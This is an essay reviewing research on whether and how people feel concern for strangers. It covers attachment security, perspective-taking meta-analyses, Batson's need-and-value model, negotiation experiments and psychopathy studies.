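The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain such ties. Mikulincer and Shaver (2007) describe its main ideas in *Boosting Attachment Security to Promote Mental Health, Prosocial Values, and Inter-Group Tolerance*. Because human infants are helpless for so long, those who stayed close to a protector were more likely to survive. When something frightens a child, she seeks out an attachment figure, usually a parent. If the parent comforts her, she feels secure and goes back to what she was doing. A child whose parents are unreliable may become anxious, constantly checking that they are still there, or avoidant, trying not to need anyone. Adults also have attachment figures, such as partners, friends, therapists or even God. Later relationships can make an insecure person more secure.

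Bowlby thought that people also have a caregiving system, which responds to someone else's need for protection. Shaver, Mikulincer and Cassidy (2018), in *Attachment and prosocial behavior*, apply this system to people's responses to others in general, as well as to a parent's response to a child's distress. On this theory, a person who is worried about her own safety has little attention left for anyone else, while a secure person can notice that somebody needs help. Her concern depends on her bond with whoever makes her feel safe, and she can feel it without a bond with the person in trouble.

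If the theory is right, securely attached children should be more empathic, and on average they are. In *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 50 studies with 24,572 participants aged 2 to 20. The correlation between secure attachment and empathy was 0.26, which means that security is associated with about 7 per cent of the variation in empathy. Avoidant attachment had a weak negative correlation with empathy (−0.10), and anxious attachment had no reliable correlation with it.

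The figure is lower for the kinds of empathy most in dispute here. Security correlated at 0.26 with understanding other people's feelings, but only at 0.16 with sharing or responding to them emotionally. Unpublished studies also found a weaker relation (0.15) than published ones (0.28), so the published literature may overstate the link. Most of the studies relied on young people's answers to questionnaires about themselves, and someone who likes to describe himself as warm will probably report both good relationships and plenty of empathy.

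A correlation also doesn't show whether secure attachment leads to empathy or the reverse. Xu and colleagues point out that empathic children may find it easier to form secure friendships, and that attachment and empathy may strengthen each other over the years. Parents and children also share genes, so an even-tempered parent may have an even-tempered child who is both secure and kind, without either trait causing the other.

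Following children over time helps a little. *A short-term longitudinal study of correlates and sequelae of attachment security in autism* followed about thirty autistic children for a year. Empathy ratings rose among those who were securely attached at the start and did not change among the others. However, language ability predicted overall empathy better than security did. With so few children, one or two unusual cases could also have affected the result considerably.

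### Reminders of a loved one

To find out whether security causes concern, researchers have to change how secure people feel. Mikulincer and Shaver do this with reminders, a method they call security priming. They may ask people to remember a time when somebody comforted them, or show them a Picasso drawing of a mother holding a baby, sometimes too briefly for people to consciously see it. A comparison group sees something pleasant but unrelated to attachment, such as a picture of a large amount of money.

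In *Attachment, caregiving, and altruism* (2005), Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues first asked participants who gave them comfort and support. Later they showed each participant the name of one of these people, of someone close who did not play this role, or of an acquaintance. Participants then watched a woman do a series of unpleasant tasks. She became more and more upset, and when she had to touch a live tarantula, the experimenters asked the participants whether they would take her place. Those who had seen the name of a supportive person felt more compassion for her and were more willing to replace her. The researchers found this in both Israel and the United States.

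Because the experimenters decided who saw which name, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. The comparison with other close people suggests that the effect came from feeling protected and not simply from thinking about somebody one likes. The woman was a stranger throughout, so a bond with one person seems to have increased concern for a stranger within minutes.

The evidence still calls for some caution, because larger studies have failed to reproduce many well-known findings about subliminal reminders, and the details of later security experiments vary. Cassidy and colleagues (2017), in *Influences on Care for Others*, report that priming weakened people's defences against helping. But in their first study it made people less likely to avoid giving care, while in their second it made them less anxious about giving it. Either change fits the theory, though the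 evidence would be stronger if the same change had appeared in both studies.

Even if the results hold up, they do not show that early bonds are necessary. The experiments changed how secure people felt that day, not how anyone had treated them as infants. Mikulincer and Shaver think reminders can temporarily help insecure people function more securely too. People felt more compassion after seeing a supportive person's name, but the experiments did not show that everyone else felt none.

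### Children without early bonds

Nobody survives infancy without some care, so no one grows up without any contact. The nearest cases are children raised in large state institutions, where staff worked in shifts and looked after many babies at once. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions to foster families or to the care they would otherwise have received.

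Humphreys and colleagues studied these children at about age twelve in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (2015). Callous-unemotional traits include indifference to other people's feelings and a lack of guilt. Boys who had gone to foster families showed fewer of these traits than boys in the other group, but the researchers found no such difference among girls. The boys' improvement seemed to depend more on how well their carers had responded when the boys were upset than on how warm the carers were generally.

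The random assignment makes it likely that foster care caused the difference. It is harder to say which part of foster care was responsible, because a child who moves to a family also gets more conversation, play and individual attention. The finding about carers' responses to distress suggests that something like attachment matters, but the researchers could not assign those responses at random. The boys who stayed behind had more callous traits on average, but this does not mean they had no concern for anyone. The result for girls is a further reason to doubt that an early bond is strictly necessary. The study does support the view that poor early care can weaken concern and that a good family can partly repair the damage.

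Noddings remarks that attachment may be a foundation for learning empathy. A child with no loved parent may learn empathy later from a teacher or a friend, or may learn it less well.

### After the bond has done its work

A capacity can outlast the conditions that produced it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy in the case of motives. His example was a former sailor who still longs for the sea although he no longer earns his living there. Batson borrows the term for a change in how people value one another. Someone may at first value a colleague for her usefulness but come to care about her for her own sake, and would still care if she retired.

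Concern for strangers could have begun in close bonds and later become independent of them. Natural selection may have favoured concern because it kept people's own children alive, but adults also respond to the cries of babies who aren't theirs. Similarly, a woman may have learned to notice distress from a mother who noticed hers, and she keeps that skill after her mother dies.

Feeling secure is different, because people may need it repeatedly. If the priming experiments are right, a woman who has just lost her husband may for a time feel less concern for others, even though she learned how to feel it long ago. But a good friend could restore some of her sense of safety, and the friend would not need to know the stranger the woman then helps.

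## What happens when people are told to imagine a stranger's feelings

A friend's comfort may make a widow readier to feel concern for a stranger, but she still has to learn of the stranger's trouble and respond to it. Adam Smith thought people do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Since the 1960s psychologists have tested the idea by telling people what to imagine, or not to imagine, while they learn about someone in difficulty. That person is nearly always a stranger, so the experiments bear directly on whether imagination can produce concern without a bond.

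### The standard experiment

Stotland published the first experiments of this kind in 1969. His volunteers watched a man whose hand was in a machine that appeared to heat it painfully. Stotland asked some of them to imagine how the man felt (imagine-other), some to imagine how they would feel with their own hand in the machine (imagine-self), and the rest to watch him closely. Both forms of perspective-taking produced stronger reactions than watching did.

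Miho Toi and Batson made the method popular in 1982. Students in their study listened to a recorded interview with Carol, a fellow student who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her classes. They told some students to imagine Carol's feelings and others to concentrate on the facts. The students who imagined her feelings reported more empathic concern.

Most later researchers have kept to this pattern. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) quotes typical instructions from a 1997 experiment in which Batson used a radio interview. The imagine-other group is told to imagine how the person in the interview feels about what has happened and how it has affected that person's life, without worrying about taking in every detail. The imagine-self group is told to imagine how they themselves would feel if it had happened to them.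 The remain-objective group is told to stay detached and avoid getting caught up in what the person has been through. Participants then rate how strongly they feel emotions such as sympathy, tenderness and compassion, usually from 1 to 7, on a list that also includes some unrelated emotions.

In the 1997 experiment, people who imagined how the stranger felt and people who imagined themselves in the stranger's situation both felt more concern than people who stayed objective. Those who imagined themselves in the situation also felt more personal distress, as Batson's example of the friend who is losing her job would suggest.

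When people told to imagine a stranger's feelings feel more concern than people told to stay objective, imagining may have raised concern above its usual level, staying objective may have lowered it, or both may have happened. To find out, researchers need a third group who hear the same interview with no instructions, or with instructions to respond as they normally would. For decades most researchers left this group out. This was reasonable, because they usually wanted to know whether concern leads people to help, and for that they needed only two groups who felt different amounts of it.

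### Adding up fifty years of experiments

McAuliffe and his co-authors collected 85 published and unpublished papers that compared at least two of these conditions. They combined the 177 comparisons from these papers in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. For example, in an online experiment that McAuliffe and other colleagues ran in 2018, people who heard about a victim without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on average, while people told to stay objective rated theirs at 5.07. Individual ratings typically differed from their group's average by about 1.2 points, so the 0.6-point gap gives a *g* of about 0.5.

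The table gives the combined results. The interval in the last column is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine-self against remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions against remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
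| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Imagine-other against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

The remaining three comparisons set imagine-self against no instructions, and McAuliffe and colleagues thought three too few to combine.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.68 means that about three-quarters of the people who imagined the victim's feelings reported more concern than the average person who stayed objective. A *g* of 0.08 means that about 53 per cent of those who imagined the victim's feelings reported more concern than the average person without instructions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the instructions had no effect.

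These figures are slightly inconsistent. If people without instructions are 0.45 above the objective group, and people told to imagine are 0.08 above those without instructions, the imagine group should be about 0.53 above the objective group, not 0.68. The most likely explanation is that experiments with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Of the 107 comparisons between imagine-other and remain-objective, 90 were statistically significant, more than one would expect from such small samples.

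McAuliffe and colleagues therefore tried eight corrections for bias, which give different results for this comparison. The most severe reduces the difference to 0.05, which would mean that imagining and staying objective lead to practically the same concern. They doubt this because the other comparisons suggest that staying objective lowers concern, and that people who imagine feel at least as much as people given no instructions. If both are true, people who imagine must feel more concern than people who stay objective. Several of the milder corrections give about 0.5, roughly what one would expect from the rest of the table.

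The corrections have less effect on comparisons with the group given no instructions. That group still scores 0.36 to 0.53 higher than the objective group, though the interval just includes zero under the most severe correction. The advantage of imagining over no instructions is at most 0.10.

None of the 18 experiments behind that last figure was large enough to detect such a small effect reliably, but together they make a large effect unlikely. Given the spread of ratings in the 2018 experiment, even the top of the interval, 0.17, would be about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale.

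### Concern without instructions

The people who averaged 5.67 in 2018 had no prior relationship with the victim, and nobody had asked them to imagine anything. Even those who were trying to stay detached averaged a full point above the middle of the scale. People evidently feel a good deal of concern for strangers by default, at least after listening to their story.

A high number on a rating scale is weak evidence of concern by itself. Someone may circle a 6 next to "sympathetic" because it seems the decent answer, and nobody knows how much feeling a 6 represents. McAuliffe and colleagues accept this and rely on the drop in the objective group, since an instruction to hold back can lower concern only if people would otherwise feel some.

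People told to imagine the victim's feelings report hardly more concern than people given no instructions, even though their instructions hint at the desired answer as clearly as instructions to be detached do. This weakens the objection that people told to be detached simply report what the experimenter seems to want, because hints would have to lower reported concern without raising it. The objection still has some force, since people given no instructions may have already guessed that the experimenter hoped for sympathy.

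This is also not the default that de Vignemont and Jacob deny, which is the sharing of another's pain. These ratings measure concern.

The meta-analysis also changes how some earlier experiments should be read. In 1995, Batson and colleagues found that people who had imagined a needy person's feelings were more willing to give that person an unfair advantage over others than people who had stayed objective. People may be just as partial when given no instructions, so the difference may have arisen because staying objective made the second group fairer than usual, rather than because imagination made the first group partial. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that courts could use this by reminding judges and jurors to remain objective.

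### Why imagining may still matter

Perspective-taking may still affect concern. People may already be imagining the victim's feelings before anyone suggests it, so the instruction would change little. Similarly, telling someone to breathe makes little difference because they are already breathing, but telling them to hold their breath soon does. Michael McCullough, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, offers two readings of the results on his website. The gloomy one is that psychologists' main tool for increasing empathy does not work. The hopeful one is that we may take needy people's perspectives so intuitively that deliberate effort adds nothing.

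In 2004, Mark Davis and colleagues asked people what went through their minds as they learned about a victim. People who responded naturally reported the same thoughts and feelings about her as people who deliberately took her perspective. Only people who tried not to consider her feelings had many distracting thoughts, such as what she looked like, because they had to find something else to think about. They still reported strong feelings for her.

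People might imagine a stranger's feelings automatically, or they might routinely make an effort that they barely notice. Both could be true in different situations. Matthew Lieberman and Sylvia Morelli found that giving people a second mental task weakens parts of the empathic response, which suggests that effort is involved at least some of the time. If so, a tired or busy person could fail to feel concern for a stranger without being callous.

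The experiments do not prove that imagination produces the concern people feel without instructions. The remain-objective instructions combine two requests, to stop imagining the victim's feelings and to stay detached, and detachment might reduce concern directly, even if people still imagine those feelings. An experimenter could test this by keeping people from imagining the victim's feelings without mentioning feelings or detachment, perhaps by having them check the interview for grammatical mistakes. If they felt as much concern as people without instructions, imagining would matter less than it seems to.

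Volunteers in the laboratory have also agreed to sit through the whole interview, whereas the reader in Leeds can turn the page when she sees the word "flood". McAuliffe and colleagues cite research in which people avoided situations that they expected to arouse empathy, particularly when helping would require a sacrifice. They might do so because they correctly expect to feel concern once they know the story. If so, the reader's decision to read about the farmer could matter a great deal, even if an instruction to imagine his feelings would add little once she was reading.

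### Which strangers, and which people

The strangers in these experiments were relatively easy to empathize with. Researchers usually presented one person who deserved help, and even when they chose somebody from a stigmatized group, that person was a victim or a remorseful offender. Most participants were students in North America or Western Europe. They had no bond with Carol, but many went to the same sort of university and could easily imagine missing a month of lectures.

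Only 41 of the 177 comparisons involved a target whom the researchers had deliberately presented as a member of an out-group. In experiments that compared imagining with no instructions, imagining did less to raise concern for these targets than for others, and even seemed to lower it slightly. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that this result is a false positive, because it weakened when they defined out-groups more broadly and nothing similar appeared in the much larger set of comparisons with instructions to remain objective. There are too few experiments to say much more.

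Instructions to imagine a stranger's feelings may affect some people more than others. In a few experiments, including the one from 2018, imagining raised concern mainly in people who scored low on agreeableness or on their general tendency to feel concern. They may be the minority who do not take a victim's perspective unless asked. Some evidence also suggests that instructions help when there are many victims, a situation in which people usually feel less concern. If that holds up, an instruction might raise concern more in Smith's European, faced with a hundred million deaths in China, than in someone reading about one farmer.

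The victims' troubles may have been so severe that people felt empathy without being told to imagine the victims' feelings, and instructions might have more effect when the problem is smaller. An experiment tested this by having 303 college students read posts about experiences that were negative but not terrible. Students told to take the writers' perspective felt no more empathic concern, or any other empathic emotion, than students given no instructions, but they were more likely to write a note to the person who wrote the post.

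The notes are hard to interpret. Imagining someone's position may give people an idea of how to help without making them feel more, or the instructions may have suggested that the experimenters hoped for kindness. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and Gari Walkowitz had found the opposite pattern in 2019, with a target who was not in need. Perspective-taking raised concern, but people did not give the target more money.

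All of these findings rest on people's reports of their own feelings. McAuliffe and colleagues chose self-reports because few of the experiments had measured anything else, and because ratings can distinguish concern from distress better than heart rate can. The ratings still combine tenderness towards the vulnerable with sympathy for someone currently in trouble. An instruction might affect only one of these, and the combined score would not show it.

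### A pig and a copied brain

If people already take the perspective of a fellow student, instructions might have more effect when the target is someone or something whose perspective they rarely consider. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested this in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, using two targets very unlike a friend.

In the first experiment, 271 adults in the United States read an article about a farmed pig that lives in a crowded shed and eventually goes to slaughter. In the second, 273 adults read about a future in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. The article described one "emulation" that works in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. In both experiments, the researchers told some people to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, told others to stay objective, and gave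 the rest no instructions. Participants then rated how much they had focused on its feelings, on a scale from 1 to 5. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how much empathic concern they had felt and how much moral concern people should show to farmed pigs or emulations in general.

| Average rating | Told to imagine | No instructions | Told to stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the pig's feelings | 4.17 | 3.44 | 2.73 |
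| Empathic concern for the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Focus on the emulation's feelings | 3.80 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Empathic concern for the emulation | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

People given no instructions focused on the target's feelings much more than people who were trying to be objective, which supports the idea that people take a perspective unprompted. People told to imagine the target's feelings focused on them even more, so people do not do this as fully as they can without being asked. The extra focus brought little extra concern. The increase in concern was roughly *g* = 0.28 for the pig and about half that for the emulation. Both are larger than the 0.08 for human targets, but with around 90 people in each group, either could be due to chance.

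Ladak, Wilks and Anthis offer a possible explanation in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Groups*, an earlier version of the paper. We naturally imagine the feelings of people close to us, so we don't need instructions. Doing this for a pig comes less naturally, so a reminder helps. Doing it for a software copy of a brain in an imagined future may be so unnatural that even a reminder doesn't help. They call this speculative, and the difference between the two experiments is too small to support it firmly. Readers also rated the software copy much less believable than the pig (2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32), so they may have felt less for it because they didn't think it would ever exist.

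The same early version reports that people found it easier to take the target's perspective than to stay objective, both for the pig and for the emulation. This may be surprising, because they had never met either target and nobody has built such an emulation.

Imagining also didn't reliably change how much moral concern people thought pigs or emulations deserve. Ladak and colleagues found signs that two influences cancelled out. People who imagined felt more concern for the target and closer to it than people who stayed objective, and these feelings went with higher moral ratings for the group. But among people with similar feelings, those who stayed objective tended to give higher ratings. Detachment may have helped them consider whether a being's species or material should matter. Hume's general point of view was meant to do something similar for our judgements of distant people. The explanation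 remains a guess because the researchers could assign the instructions but not the feelings.

### Practising compassion

Telling people to imagine a stranger's feelings adds almost nothing to the compassion they feel by default, but they may still be capable of more. A sentence or two of instructions is a weak intervention, and volunteers have little reason to try hard. Researchers have therefore tried to increase compassion through training, in which people repeatedly practise wishing others well, often beginning with someone they love and moving on to strangers and people they find difficult.

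Susanne Leiberg, Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer reported in 2011 that people who took a short compassion course helped strangers more in a computer game than people who practised memorizing things. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues compared two weeks of compassion training with two weeks of practice in thinking about upsetting events less negatively. The people with compassion training later spent more of their own money on a stranger whom another player had treated unfairly. Neither team had selected people who were unusually lacking in concern, so McAuliffe and colleagues take the results as a sign that ordinary people can feel more than they normally do.

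Some reviews and later experiments suggest that the benefit of compassion training may disappear when the comparison group does something equally engaging rather than nothing. Participants also know what the training is supposed to do, and this knowledge alone may change how they answer questions and behave afterwards.

The training resembles some accounts of how bonds help, because it often starts from affection for a particular person and tries to extend it to others. The reminders of supportive people in Mikulincer and Shaver's experiments may do the same within minutes. If the training works, it might work partly through people's existing bonds, though not bonds with the strangers they go on to help.

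### Imagining and being right

Concern for a stranger may be based on a mistaken idea of what the stranger feels. Most people expect that taking someone's perspective will make their judgments of that person more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking*, a 2018 paper by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments that tested this. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, tried to detect lies, and predicted what their own spouse would enjoy doing. Only some were told to take the other person's perspective.

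The instructions did not consistently improve accuracy. Overall, they made people slightly less accurate and occasionally more confident. People relied less on their own preferences when they took the other person's perspective, but the assumptions they used instead were no more accurate. For example, a man who hates camping may correctly remind himself that his wife is different from him, then wrongly conclude that she would love it.

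The couples in these experiments had plenty of shared history, but perspective-taking still did not help them predict each other. Perhaps they already knew what they could work out, and imagining gave them no new information. In a final experiment, couples who could ask each other about the topics beforehand became more accurate.

Similarly, the reader in Leeds can imagine the farmer's grief vividly and feel real concern for him, but she cannot learn by thinking harder whether he wants company, money for seed or news of the search. To find out, she would have to read what he says or write to him and ask.

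## Why understanding another person sometimes brings concern and sometimes does not

Suppose the farmer writes back to the reader in Leeds and explains exactly what he needs. A land dealer could understand the letter just as well and use it to make a low offer, like the buyer's agent in the house sale. Something other than understanding must explain why only the reader is concerned for the farmer.

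Batson argues in his National Humanities Center essay that concern comes from seeing that someone is in need and valuing that person's welfare. The dealer sees the need but doesn't value the farmer's welfare. A restaurant owner who worries about his cook's health only because Saturday is fully booked doesn't value the cook's welfare in Batson's sense either.

Batson had earlier given perspective-taking a more central role. Cialdini and colleagues, who compared concern for friends and strangers, describe a 1991 model in which people take someone's perspective because they feel attached to that person or because an experimenter tells them to, and doing so produces concern. In the later model, perspective-taking is one way to meet the two conditions rather than a condition itself.

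### Need and value

*The effect of conversation on altruism* (Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Batson's reasoning. Seeing that someone is in need means noticing a gap between how they are and how it would be good for them to be, for example in their health, safety or mood. In an early experiment by Berger, observers watched a person who did or did not seem to receive electric shocks, and who did or did not move an arm. Only the combination implied pain, and the observers who saw both had the strongest physiological reactions. This shows that people react to need, but not that they react with concern, because a racing heart could just as easily be a sign of alarm.

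Seeing that someone is in need is not enough to produce concern, because people may enjoy the misfortunes of someone they dislike. Batson also had a theoretical reason for making value part of his model. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, bases the model on theories that people respond emotionally only when something they value is at stake. A fall in a company's share price, for example, upsets the people who own the shares, and perhaps their families, but not others.

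Batson reconciles this view with concern for strangers by arguing that people usually place at least a moderate value on a stranger's welfare unless they have a reason to dislike the stranger. This would explain why volunteers who hear about a stranger's accident feel concern without being told to imagine it. It would also explain why imagining often seems to produce concern in the laboratory, since the stranger already matters a little to the volunteers.

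When a person does not matter to us, imagining their position may not lead to concern. In the comments under his essay, Batson mentions people who imagine themselves in someone's place to compare reactions, and then think less of the other person. A woman who went back to work three days after her father's funeral may imagine a colleague's bereavement quite accurately and conclude that he is making a fuss.

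The idea that people value strangers by default is a convenient assumption, and it risks the same circularity as de Vignemont and Jacob's caring condition. To avoid this, researchers have to change how much volunteers value someone and see whether concern changes too.

### Influence in both directions

In the first two of the four experiments in *Information Function of Empathic Emotion* (Batson, Turk and colleagues, 1995), volunteers who were led to think that another person was similar to them valued that person's welfare more, and felt more empathy when the person turned out to be in need. Similarity can be one reason for valuing someone without being the only or strongest reason, so these results need not conflict with the later experiment in which women felt least concern for the Kayla who was most like themselves.

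The other two experiments first increased volunteers' empathy, one by telling them to take the perspective of a person in need and the other by giving them false information about how strongly their own bodies were reacting. In both experiments, the volunteers then valued the person's welfare more. Batson and colleagues think that people use their feelings as evidence of what they value. For example, a man may realise that he is fond of his neighbour only when he notices how relieved he is that her medical tests were clear. In the experiment with false information, some volunteers apparently came to value the person partly because they were wrong about how their own bodies were reacting.

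The volunteers still valued the person after their empathy had faded. The reader in Leeds may likewise stop grieving for the farmer by the weekend but still want things to go well for him. She would then value his welfare without having a bond with him.

Batson and other colleagues published two more experiments in *An additional antecedent of empathic concern* (2007). In the first, they varied both how much volunteers valued a person in need and whether the volunteers took that person's perspective. Valuing the person more and taking their perspective each independently increased concern, and greater concern led to more help. In the second experiment, they varied only the valuing. Volunteers who valued the person more took the person's perspective more without being asked, which partly explained why they felt more concern.

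Together, the experiments suggest that valuing someone leads to perspective-taking and concern, and that perspective-taking can also lead to concern and valuing. Perspective-taking had an independent effect in the first 2007 experiment, which means it is more than a by-product of valuing. Batson can still argue that it works by making the person's need more vivid or by making the person matter more, as it did in 1995.

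The experiments show that valuing a person more produces more concern for them. That would be true even if some concern could arise without valuing, so the experiments also do not show that valuing is necessary. They involved people with no close tie, and the psychologist Eric Stocks pointed out in the comments under Batson's essay that nobody yet knew whether perspective-taking works the same way between people who are close.

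### A worked illustration

Some simple arithmetic can show how need and value might work together. It is an illustration and not Batson's own formula, and the numbers are invented:

concern = perceived need × value placed on the target

Suppose a fire destroys Maria's bakery, and four people hear about it: a friend, a stranger, a rival baker, and an insurance assessor who is indifferent to her. Knowing only that the building has burnt down, they each rate her need at 4 out of 10. Then each imagines her evening, with staff to tell and a loan still to repay, and raises the rating to 8. The value each person places on her welfare can range from −1 to 1, with a negative value indicating pleasure at her misfortune.

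| Who hears of the fire | Value placed on Maria's welfare | Concern when need seems to be 4 | Concern when need seems to be 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Stranger | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Indifferent assessor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival baker | −0.5 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose a friend, a stranger, a rival and an assessor all have the same understanding of Maria's situation after a fire. This understanding makes the friend and the stranger sorrier for her and the rival more pleased, while the assessor calculates her loss more accurately and feels nothing. Friendship matters because it makes a person value Maria's welfare more, but the stranger values it enough to feel concern too. A friend who hasn't heard about the fire feels no concern because they don't know she needs help.

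The arithmetic treats value as fixed, but the 1995 experiments suggest that imagining Maria's evening might raise it. The stranger's 0.4 could become 0.6, and even the rival might soften toward her. The arithmetic also predicts no concern when the other person needs nothing, but Lishner wrote that he feels tenderness and compassion when his pug snores contentedly.

### Rivals and opponents

A 2011 study of baseball fans illustrates the negative value in the table. Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of devoted fans of two rival teams, the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees. The fans reported pleasure when the rival team failed, even against a third team, and activity increased in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. Fans who showed more of this activity also said they would be more likely to harm a supporter of the rival team. Failures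 in a game are very mild misfortunes, however, and many of the same fans would presumably have been upset if a rival player had broken his neck.

Negotiators have a practical reason to understand an opponent whose interests conflict with theirs. In 2008 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The seller's minimum price was more than the buyer could pay, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was raising money for a long sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer would need staff. A pair who discovered this could agree on a lower price and a job for the seller.

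The researchers told some buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking and others to imagine what the seller was feeling. When the buyer imagined the seller's thoughts, 76 per cent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 54 per cent when the buyer imagined the seller's feelings and 39 per cent when the buyer received neither instruction. In another negotiation, which covered several issues, people who considered the other side's thoughts also gained more for themselves. Sellers benefited from a deal too, so the buyers were not exploiting them, but the results show that people can use an understanding of someone's aims without feeling much for them.

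Imagining an opponent's thoughts can make people behave more selfishly. In 2006 Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman studied groups whose members had to share a limited resource, such as a stock of fish. People who considered the other members' perspectives thought a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but in competitive groups they took more than people who had not considered them. Thinking about the others' position had led them to expect greed.

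Jason Pierce, Galinsky and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2013. Perspective-taking encouraged goodwill in cooperative settings, but in competitive ones it made people more willing to deceive a partner or cheat. They called perspective-taking a "relational amplifier", meaning that it strengthens whatever the relationship already contains. In Maria's case, likewise, a clearer view of her need doubles both the friend's concern and the rival's pleasure. Unlike the rival baker, though, the people who cheated seem to have been protecting themselves from what they expected the other person to do, which does not require wanting that person to suffer.

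Some evidence suggests that people who understand others well are not always more generous, even when they are not competing. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. Maalouly and colleagues cite research by Edele and others in which players inclined to share other people's feelings gave more, while players good at recognizing feelings did not reliably give more.

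### Psychopathy

A competitor may care about the same opponent once the game is over, but in psychopathy the lack of concern is more lasting. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotions and a readiness to manipulate people. In the comments under Batson's essay, de Waal described the fraudster Bernie Madoff as a psychopath who could put himself in other people's shoes and used this to exploit them. De Waal had not examined Madoff, but his description raises the testable question of whether people with psychopathy lack the ability to respond to another's feelings or have it and seldom use it.

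Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues investigated this in 2013 with 18 male offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. The men lay in a scanner and watched films of one hand touching another. In some films the touch was loving, and in others one hand hurt the other or pushed it away. The researchers first let the men watch as they liked, then showed the films again and asked the men to try to feel with the people in them. Finally, they touched the men's own hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions these experiences activated.

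When the men watched without instructions, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the other men. When the researchers asked the men to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathy is not simply an inability to respond to others' experiences, since the offenders could produce a nearly normal response but usually did not do so unprompted.

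Another study suggests that the same is true of simpler kinds of perspective-taking. Most people find it slightly harder to report how many dots they can see on a screen if a figure in the picture can see a different number, because they register the figure's view without meaning to. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers gave this task to 106 male prisoners. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits showed less of this interference, but they could report what the figure saw when asked.

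These findings fit Batson's model well. In the second 2007 experiment, people who valued someone more took that person's perspective without prompting. If people with psychopathy place little value on others' welfare, one would expect them to be able to take another person's perspective but to do it mainly when they have some other reason, such as wanting that person's money.

A larger study complicates this account. In 2013 Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injuries to hands and feet. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed a typical response in the regions involved in pain when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to someone else. The amygdala and insula were less active in prisoners with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy. Among the prisoners with high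 psychopathy scores, those with more of these traits had a stronger response in the ventral striatum.

The offenders in Meffert's study might have followed the instruction to "feel with" the hands in the films by imagining that the hands were their own, which Decety's prisoners could do quite normally. The two results would then be compatible, because people with psychopathy could respond vividly on request, but only to their own imagined pain. Showing Meffert's films with instructions that carefully separate imagining oneself in pain from imagining the other person's pain could test this.

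Neither experiment measured concern directly, and neither measured how much each prisoner valued the people in the films and pictures. The earlier doubts about what insula activity shows apply here too, and the ventral striatum reacts to things besides pleasure, so its response may not indicate enjoyment. The studies therefore support the view that someone can imagine another's pain without caring about it, but they do not prove that a lack of valuing prevents concern. It would help to know whether an offender who practises imagining others' feelings comes to value them more, as the students did in 1995.

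### Oneness

Cialdini and colleagues think that people help because they feel a oneness with the other person, not because they feel concern. They argue that perspective-taking, like closeness, increases this oneness. Helping the other person is then partly helping oneself, so they call it "nonaltruistic", though they avoid calling it selfish.

Students rated their oneness with another person in two ways. They chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and they said how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In the third experiment, 263 students imagined someone who needed help with a phone call, had just lost their home, or had died and left two children. The table gives the average concern students reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, at each degree of closeness.

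| Situation | Near-stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help with a phone call | 2.87 | 3.49 | 4.55 | 4.66 |
| Has lost their home | 3.56 | 4.34 | 4.90 | 5.66 |
| Has died, leaving two children | 4.53 | 4.51 | 5.41 | 6.21 |

Concern increased with need as well as with closeness. The effect of need was large enough that a near-stranger's death aroused about as much concern as a close relative's trouble with a phone call. Need had no such effect on oneness, which is some reason to think that concern and oneness are different things.

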